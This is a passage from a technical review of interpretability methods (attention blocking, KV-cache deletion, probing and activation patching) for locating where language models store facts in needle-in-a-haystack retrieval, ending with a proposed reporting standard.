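Function words and punctuation, such as commas, hold a text together but carry little meaning by themselves. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation form a chain that passes information along a text. They reasoned that if so, making a model attend to these tokens more should help it use distant context.

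They added a constant δ to the attention score of every function token, in every head and layer, before the softmax. They report that setting δ = 2 raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to five percentage points, but they ran that test with only two random seeds.

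Even if relay is common, there is little reason to expect this intervention to help. It increases attention to every "the" and every comma, but only a few of them could contain the information needed for a particular prediction, and the model may already attend to those few as much as it should. The null results are therefore stronger evidence against this simple way of exploiting relay than against relay itself.

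The reported rise in attention is oddly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. For attention on a function token to rise by only 16% to 24% in a single head, such tokens would already need about four fifths of that head's attention. For OPT-1.3B, the starting value in this check, 0.0113, also matches the paper's average for all tokens at a distance of five. The check may have averaged over all tokens, in which case attention to function tokens probably rose much more than the paper reports.

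It is also unclear what failed to improve, because Dangal and Shakya report changes in "degradation", which they define as the decline of attention with distance, but interpret them as changes in how well the models use context. They acknowledge other gaps. They checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although the null results that matter most are at 40 to 90. They tested only models with fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, used texts of at most 512 tokens, and did not intervene on the values that these tokens pass on.

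In a separate experiment, commas were inserted between neighbouring content words. At a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. In Llama 3.2 3B, at 50 tokens, commas moved the target word up 3,294 places in the model's ranking of possible next words, compared with 280 for random words.

They conclude that function tokens matter more for what their internal states contain than for how much attention they receive. The GPT-2 result supports this only weakly, because a comma may disturb a sentence less than a random word does. The Llama result looks more like a real benefit. But the random words were also inserted in different places from the commas, and the commas could have improved predictions by making sentence structure clearer rather than by relaying information. Patching the commas' values,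 as Tigges and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

### Disrupting one position at a time

If later tokens relay earlier content, disrupting one of them should affect the model's recall of other tokens. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained the small version of GPT-2 from scratch to read a list of 64 nouns and repeat them in any order, then disrupted attention at single positions. Recall dropped for the word at that position and for the words immediately before and after it. Disrupting the first token, however, reduced recall across the whole list.

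The local damage suggests that the model did not depend on any single word in the middle of the list for information about distant words. If word 40 had held the only usable copy of words 1 to 39, disrupting it should have damaged all of them. The test could miss copies spread over many words, because it disrupts only one position at a time.

The damage at the disrupted word itself also does not show that the model read the word directly. If the disruption stopped every later token from attending to that position, it would have prevented relay through those tokens as well as direct reading. Salvatore and colleagues do not say whether it affected attention to the position, attention from it, or both. The harm to neighbouring words can be explained without shared storage, because the model tends to recall words in list order and losing one word can interrupt recall of the next.

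The first token was an attention sink in these models and comes before the rest of the list, so the wider damage from disrupting it is not evidence that the fact passes to later tokens.

### Deleting the needle from the cache

Engineers delete cache entries to save memory, and researchers can use the same operation to test whether a fact passes to later tokens. If they delete the needle's entries after the model has processed the prompt, the answer's tokens cannot attend to the needle directly, but the entries for later prompt tokens still contain any information already copied from it.

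For a single attention head, deletion has the same effect as blocking. If the deleted token had weight α and value v, and the head's output was o, Go and Park show that the output changes by

Δo = α(o − v) / (1 − α)

Unlike the blocking of one head, though, deletion usually affects many heads and layers, and it lasts for the rest of the answer. Its timing determines where a surviving copy could be:

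| When the needle's entries disappear | Where a standard transformer could still have the fact |
|---|---|
| After the haystack, before the question | Later haystack tokens |
| After the question, before the last prompt token | Later haystack tokens and the question |
| After the whole prompt | All of these and the last prompt token, which has already determined the first answer token |
| Partway through the answer | All of these and the answer so far |

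*SelKV* (2026), a paper on cache compression, states that every method that deletes entries permanently destroys the information in them. Deletion does destroy the copy in those entries, but if relay has taken place, some of the information survives elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment with outdated records is still the clearest example of information passing to later tokens. Hiding the records' own entries did much less harm than hiding them and also rebuilding the later entries without the records. But the later entries seem to have held mostly links between names, so the result is better evidence that later tokens hold useful information about a fact than that they hold its exact words.

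Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, reached a more sceptical view of relay. In their main setting, five Llama and Qwen models read an invented passage, lost up to 90% of its cache entries, and only then saw the question. Made-up answers became much more common when about 90% of the entries were gone. The researchers also measured the share of the answer's tokens that had disappeared from every head at once:

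global eviction ratio = (answer tokens deleted in all heads) / (all answer tokens)

This ratio correlated strongly with the rate of made-up answers. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues take this as a sign that other tokens had copied little of the answer before the deletion.

The correlation is poor evidence for that conclusion. A method that deletes 90% of the cache also deletes the entries for most of the later tokens that could have held a copy. As more is deleted, the answer's own entries and any later copies disappear together, so the correlation would appear whether the fact stays at its own tokens or passes to later ones. Replacing the whole prompt's cache with content-free entries, as Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues did, has the same limitation.

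The sudden failure near 90% doesn't need a special explanation either. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues show that if k separate heads can each reach a token, and each keeps it independently with probability p, the chance that at least one still has it is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If eight heads can each read the fact directly and each loses entries independently, the chance that at least one still has the fact's entry is 99.6% when half the entries are deleted, 83% when 80% are deleted, and 57% when 90% are deleted. Deletions in real models are not independent across heads, but the calculation shows how direct reading through several heads could survive moderate compression and then fail quickly.

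The same paper distinguishes whether compression keeps information, whether the model can still reach it, and whether the model uses it. These correspond closely to present, accessible and used. Some answers were wrong even though the needed tokens had survived in at least one head. Probes on the models' internal states could also remain accurate when the answers were wrong. However, the probes predicted only the type of the correct answer, such as a person or a place. The word "who" in a question is enough to indicate a person even if the model has lost the name, so a successful probe of this kind does not show that the fact itself was present.

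A sharper test would delete only the needle's entries, in every layer, before the question appears. A control run would delete an equally long stretch of irrelevant text. If the model could still reproduce a random code that appeared in the needle, later haystack tokens must have held it. If it could not, those later tokens might lack the code, or they might hold it in a form the model has not learned to read.

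The opposite manipulation keeps the needle's entries but prevents later text from attending to the needle. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which Qwen3-14B processes a long text in separate chunks that cannot attend to one another. Needle retrieval is nearly perfect with normal processing, but with separate chunks it gets much worse as the text grows. Recomputing a small number of selected tokens restores most of the lost performance.

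The repair could come from better entries at the needle itself, because the method selects tokens partly for their relevance to the prompt and may well recompute the needle's own. The result therefore doesn't show that later tokens have to relay the needle or guide attention to it. Processing chunks separately can also disturb the position numbering and give each chunk its own attention sink. Recomputing only tokens after the needle, with the same position numbers throughout, would rule out some of these explanations.

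Models can also learn to pass facts to later tokens if their design encourages it. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that condenses earlier text into summaries that later tokens can attend to, and calls this mechanism a "compressed relay". The model finds needles almost perfectly in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. But it also uses some full attention, so its scores don't show how many needles it retrieved through the summaries.

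## What further evidence would show where the information is?

To show that a particular state stores a fact, researchers need positive evidence as well as ablations. They should be able to decode the fact from that state, and copying the state into the model's run on another prompt should change the answer to match the fact.

### Decoding the fact with a probe

A probe tests whether a model's internal state at a given token contains a particular fact. Suppose a researcher writes 2,000 long prompts, each containing the sentence "The parcel is in [city]." with one of 20 cities, and saves the residual vector at the full stop after the city. The researcher then trains a linear classifier, the probe, to predict the city from 1,600 of these vectors and tests it on the other 400. If the probe is right 90% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing, the vectors contain information about the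 city. That information must have come from earlier tokens, because the full stop is the same in every prompt.

The researcher has to assign the cities to haystacks at random, or the probe may learn to predict Oslo from a haystack about fjords. A probe trained on the layer's cached keys and values, which can hold less information than the residual vector, gives a better idea of what later tokens could read than a probe trained on the residual vector itself. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it could be spread over several tokens or stored in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

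Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule, such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", and a field with the order's status. Probes on the tokens after the field could decode both the status and the decision that followed from it, but Li needed patching to find out which of the two the model relied on.

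### Restoring a state and corrupting one

Take a clean prompt that says "The parcel is in Oslo" and a corrupted prompt with a sentence of the same length about the weather in its place. A researcher can copy a state from the clean run into the corrupted run and see whether "Oslo" comes back. Or they can copy the corrupted state into the clean run and see whether "Oslo" disappears. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain, restoring tests whether a state is sufficient for the answer, corrupting tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other:

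| How the model uses two states | Restoring only one of them | Corrupting only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | The answer returns | The answer survives |
| It needs both | The answer stays wrong | The answer is lost |

Corrupting one location at a time will miss both the needle's own entries and a copy in later tokens if either is enough for the model to answer, because the model can still use the other. Restoring one location at a time will also fail if the model needs the city from one place and information about where to find it from another, since neither is enough alone.

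Restoring can also make a state look more important than it is, because a late state already contains the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", although the model also depended on the head and both words. Similarly, restoring the last prompt token's residual stream in a late layer will bring back "Oslo" no matter where the fact was in earlier layers.

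Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates where it processes the language. If two needle prompts differ only in the city, patching can find where the model keeps the city's identity, but it will miss whatever the model uses to find the right sentence.

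### How the method changes the result

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the method of corrupting a prompt affects the results. They either added random noise to the key tokens' embeddings or replaced a name with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. In every test, they copied states from the clean run into the corrupted run. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped names, the peak was hardly noticeable, and it was two to five times lower across group sizes.

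They suspect that noise disrupts the model's computation as well as removing the fact, and their results on the Mary and John task support this. The name mover heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the names' roles exchanged, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered all of the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

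The choice of measure can also change where the information appears to be. With swapped names, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when they measured the right answer's probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference (the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's). Measuring probability can also hide heads that suppress the right answer. After a swap, the right name's probability averaged 0.03, so a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average, and the measure missed one of two heads known to suppress the right name.

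Restoring several layers together had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as restoring each layer separately and summing the effects. A peak from a group of layers therefore shows their joint effect, which no single layer need have. The results also depended on which tokens were corrupted. Corrupting the second mention of John revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the first mention and Mary's name revealed all three with almost every method.

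Logit differences can also mislead, because a model can prefer the right answer over one rival and still write something wrong. When Zhou and colleagues hid an outdated quantity, all eight models preferred the new value more strongly, but six gave fewer complete answers. A needle study should report both measures.

### Transplanting the city and the tokens after it

Suppose that prompt A says "The parcel is in Oslo" and prompt B says "The parcel is in Lima". The prompts are otherwise identical and end with the same question about the parcel, and each city name is one token. Their cache entries therefore differ only from the city onward.

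The researcher processes both prompts, starts with A's cache, and replaces some of its entries with B's in every layer. The last prompt token then has to go through the model again, so that it reads the mixed cache. "Later tokens" here means everything between the city and that last token, including most of the question. The hypotheses predict these answers:

| Hypothesis | Only the city's entries from B | Only later tokens' entries from B | Both from B |
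|---|---|---|---|
| Own-token storage, read directly | Lima | Oslo | Lima |
| Relay | Oslo | Lima | Lima |
| Guidance to a place ("the word after 'The parcel is in'") | Lima | Oslo | Lima |
| Guidance to one particular name | Unreliable | Unreliable | Lima |
| Redundant storage | Whichever copy prevails | Whichever copy prevails | Lima |

The last column is a check on the code. With both sets of entries replaced, the cache is simply B's cache, so a standard transformer has to answer "Lima". (In a hybrid model, the researcher must also choose which prompt's recurrent state to use.)

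Direct reading and guidance to a place give the same predictions because both prompts need the same guidance. To tell them apart, researchers need prompts that differ in guidance. For instance, both prompts could describe two parcels in two cities, followed by "Ignore the first parcel" in one and "Ignore the second" in the other. If transplanting the later tokens changes which city the model names, those tokens carry either guidance or a copy of the chosen city. The researchers can then put a third city's entries at the chosen parcel. The model will name the third city if it follows guidance, but not if it reads a copy. Restoring attention weights, as He and colleagues did, is another way to separate the two.

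Redundant storage produces a conflict, because one copy says Oslo and the other Lima. The written answer can hide this. Let d be the lead of Lima over Oslo in logits, and define

recovery = (d − d_A) / (d_B − d_A)

so that 0 means the model behaves as it does on A and 1 as it does on B. Suppose d is −6 on A and +6 on B. Transplanting the city's entries raises it to +3, a recovery of 0.75, and transplanting the later tokens' entries raises it to −3, a recovery of 0.25. The model writes "Lima" in the first case and "Oslo" in the second, exactly as it would if the later tokens had no influence.

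To test whether the weaker copy is enough by itself, the researcher has to remove the copy that conflicts with it. The researcher could take the city's entries from a third prompt that says "The parcel is in storage" and keep the later tokens' entries from B. If the model then answers "Lima", the later tokens hold a usable copy. Transplanting the entries for the haystack tokens and the question tokens separately would narrow down where it is.

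### Experiments that moved facts between prompts

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tried a version of the first transplant. They told LLaMA 30B, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They replaced the states at one country's name with states from another prompt and froze the states at all the other context tokens. When they replaced Alice's country, the model favoured the new country's capital for Alice and still favoured Bangkok for Bob.

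The content therefore came from the country's own token, even though the later context tokens still came from the original prompt. But the model processed the question after the replacement, so information about the new country could have reached the answer through the question's tokens.

Feng and Steinhardt also asked how the model knows which country belongs to whom. They propose that a person and their country carry a matching mark, a vector added to both of their states. They estimated the difference between the first pair's mark and the second's from 500 samples, then used it to swap the marks. These are the accuracies under the original pairing:

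| Marks swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher. The third swap is a particularly good control because it disturbs more states than either single swap but barely reduces accuracy.

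A multiple-choice task was an exception. Each line gave a letter and then an option, such as "C: Negative". Copying only the states for "ative" and the space after it from a prompt with the letters swapped was almost enough to switch the answer. Those tokens were the same in both prompts, so their states must have contained the letter, relayed across only a few tokens.

Li's results look like the opposite of Feng and Steinhardt's. Li changed an order's status so that the correct decision changed from cancelling to refusing, then recomputed only the status field's cache entries. In Llama 3.1 8B, recovery was −0.028, so the model's decision still followed the old status. Recomputing everything after the field as well necessarily gave a recovery of 1.0, because this produces the same cache as running the new prompt.

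In a more informative test, Li kept the status the same and changed one token in the rule, which also flipped the correct decision. In three models, transplanting the entries of the later tokens carried over the whole change (0.998 to 1.009), while transplanting the changed token's entries carried over none of it (−0.007 to 0.007). The eight most influential later positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random ones. In two other models the contrast was weaker, at 0.95 against 0.48. Li also created a direct conflict by inserting later entries from a prompt with the opposite decision, and the models followed those entries rather than the field.

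The two studies can both be right. In Li's study, the later tokens held a conclusion, "refuse", that the model had worked out from the rule and the status, whereas Feng and Steinhardt's model had to look up a country. Li reports that the near-zero result for the field does not fully hold when the model only has to look up an attribute nearly word for word, a task much closer to a needle test. How the question is handled could also matter. If the question's tokens collect the fact, keeping their values from before the swap makes the later tokens look decisive, while processing them after the swap makes the fact's own token look decisive.

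In Li's experiment, refreshing only the field's entries fully recovered the decision when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, but recovered nothing when it didn't. The entries were accessible in both cases, but the model used them only when it could go back and read them before deciding.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* reports that, for plain facts in hybrid Qwen3.5 models, patching the position that stated the value switched the answer completely (1.00), while patching the subject's position in the question had no effect (0.00). This is consistent with the value being stored at its own token. But the effect of a patch there can spread to every later token that reads from that position unless the researcher holds those tokens' activations fixed, and the subject's position in the question is only one of many that could hold a copy.

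### Finding an address before the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, patched the last prompt token to find out what it contains just before the model retrieves a fact. One of their prompts says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the last token's state from the source prompt into the first one. The pairs are arranged so that each kind of address leads to a different answer:

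| What the copied state contains | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| A position: the second pair | Jam |
| A word to look up: whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to one particular word: pie | Pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tea |

A model can retrieve an item from its prompt through positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. With 20 groups of items in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were items from neighbouring groups. Similarly, a probe easily told the first and last groups apart but confused those in the middle.

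A formula that combines all three mechanisms matched the model's predictions with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied state could have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source prompt so that Ann loves cod, which the first prompt never mentions. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched at the same layer as before, but it did when they patched one layer later. At the earlier layer, the last token apparently held a pointer that matched nothing in the prompt receiving the patch, and the word itself was present only from the next layer. This is good evidence for guidance, and because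 the pointer is specific to a name, one row of the transplant table lists unreliable answers as the prediction. The result also shows that moving a patch by a single layer can change the conclusion about what is stored.

These prompts were short lists. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler up to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and positional information became vague for much of the earlier text, so the mixture of mechanisms may differ in a long needle test.

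*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traces how an address, or pointer, moves between tokens in a model that reads images and text. The model computes the pointer at a word for a shape, and 16 heads then carry it to a later colon. The researchers replaced the values these heads read, one token at a time, in 500 held-out pairs of prompts, and found that the pointer came mostly from the shape word. When they blocked the 16 heads' attention to the text, the model gave its usual answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads from the same layers. To test the reverse, they patched a different pointer into the shape word but let the 16 heads read the original values, and the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. Few retrieval studies combine a block, a replacement, its reverse and a matched control.

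### Why a head attends where it does

An attention pattern shows that a head found the needle, but not what it matched. Leaving aside normalisation and position, a head's score for a pair of tokens is x·Wy, where x is the residual vector at the attending token, y is the vector at the other token, and W combines the query and key matrices. If a researcher can write the vectors as sums of features, x = Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ and y = Σⱼ bⱼgⱼ, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

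score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢ·Wgⱼ)

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a state into a few interpretable parts. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that copied the name located it partly by matching on a feature at "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had put information from "Aunt" at that position.

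Kamath and colleagues then removed this feature from the copying heads' keys but left the values unchanged. The model stopped copying "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. The name was still in the values at its own token, but the heads no longer retrieved it. This is direct evidence that retrieval can fail completely while the stored content stays intact.

Getting this effect required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when the other heads' attention was frozen, which suggests that other heads compensate. The method explains the score of one token but not directly why that token got more weight than the others in the softmax, and the known features don't account for part of each state.

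Other recent work looks for the matching signals without a full list of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for low-dimensional signals, written by some components, that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of query and key directions that carry binding information in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and measures how much each adds to the attention score. In a needle test, such methods could show whether a head attends to Dolores Park because of the words "San Francisco", its position, or a signal that the question's tokens picked up.

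### Objections to patching

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean value transplanted into a corrupted context can be incompatible with it. In an ordinary prompt, Lima's entries are never followed by tokens that the model processed after reading "Oslo". Grant and colleagues found that three methods push states outside their natural range, including Feng and Steinhardt's addition of averaged differences.

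Grant and colleagues do not conclude that these methods are invalid. Whether a deviation matters depends on the claim, and one that does not affect the model's answers could still undermine a claim about the steps that lead to them. A researcher can measure the effect of the mismatch by transplanting Oslo's entries from a prompt with the same fact but a different haystack. Any damage then comes from the transplant. An incompatible state should also usually produce varied errors. If the model consistently answers "Lima", and names other cities when the researcher transplants their entries, the entries almost certainly contain the city in a form the model can read.

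Readable is still not the same as used. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching only some directions of a state can work through a path that is normally dormant. Suppose that direction u varies with the city but no later layer reads it, while later layers would respond to direction w, which never varies. A researcher patches the direction halfway between them, (u + w)/√2. If the two prompts differ by δ along u, the patch adds

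(δ/2)(u + w)

It therefore moves the state by δ/2 along w, which the model never does by itself. The answer changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model reads the city from this direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even sensible explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and they attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Both sides accept that patching directions can be useful. Researchers testing a claim about storage can most easily avoid the dispute by transplanting a token's entire entries. This excludes this particular artefact because the model really produced each entry, although the combination of entries may still be unnatural.

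The most general objection is that several mechanisms can fit the same results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and that different algorithms could match its internal states perfectly. The networks were small and trained on toy tasks, so the researchers could enumerate the candidate circuits and algorithms. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zeroing neurons led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

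Binding research has had this problem too. Feng and Steinhardt argued informally that only their mechanism was consistent with their main findings, but most of their tests used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed three mechanisms to explain the models' answers in tests with 20 groups.

A claim about where information is stored does not require a unique circuit. Many circuits could carry "Lima" from the transplanted entries to the answer, but all of them would have to read those entries. Not knowing which circuit the model uses is a problem only if the researcher also claims that particular heads read the entries in a particular way.

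### A minimum reporting standard

A study that ablates or patches attention should report at least the following:

| Item | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Operation | The formula, and what replaces whatever the researcher removes, including any donor prompts |
| Positions | Which tokens can no longer attend to which, or whose entries change, and whether this includes the last prompt token |
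| Layers and heads | The full list, the method of choosing it, and the prompts used to choose it |
| Stage | Prefill, decoding or both, and whether the change can affect the first answer token |
| Matched controls | Equally many heads from the same layers; an irrelevant passage of equal length that gets similar attention; an ablation known to work |
| General ability | Scores on tasks that need no retrieval, with prompts of the same length |
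| Needles | Several, including random codes, with the fact both before and after the words that identify it |
| Measures and uncertainty | Logit differences, complete answers, and intervals that reflect variation between needles |

If the study uses patching, it should also report how far the altered states are from normal ones. The patching tool in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, checks for this, and the library's documentation recommends consulting the result whenever a researcher patches in zeros.

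Needle studies often have many prompts but few facts, so their uncertainty needs careful treatment. If 80 of 100 independent prompts succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If all 100 contain the San Francisco sentence, that interval describes only how the model handles this sentence at different depths and lengths. A study with 40 needles can resample the needles as well as the prompts. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* does something similar for its main experiments, whose claims and decision rules were fixed before they were run.

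A result that met this standard might read, with invented numbers: "In 8,000-token prompts, transplanting the city's own entries in all layers, before the model processed the question, switched 91% of answers to the new city (95% interval across 40 needles: 85% to 95%). Transplanting an equally long irrelevant passage switched 1%." This would show that the model can answer from those entries. The question's tokens may still have carried the city part of the way to the answer, because the model read them after the transplant.
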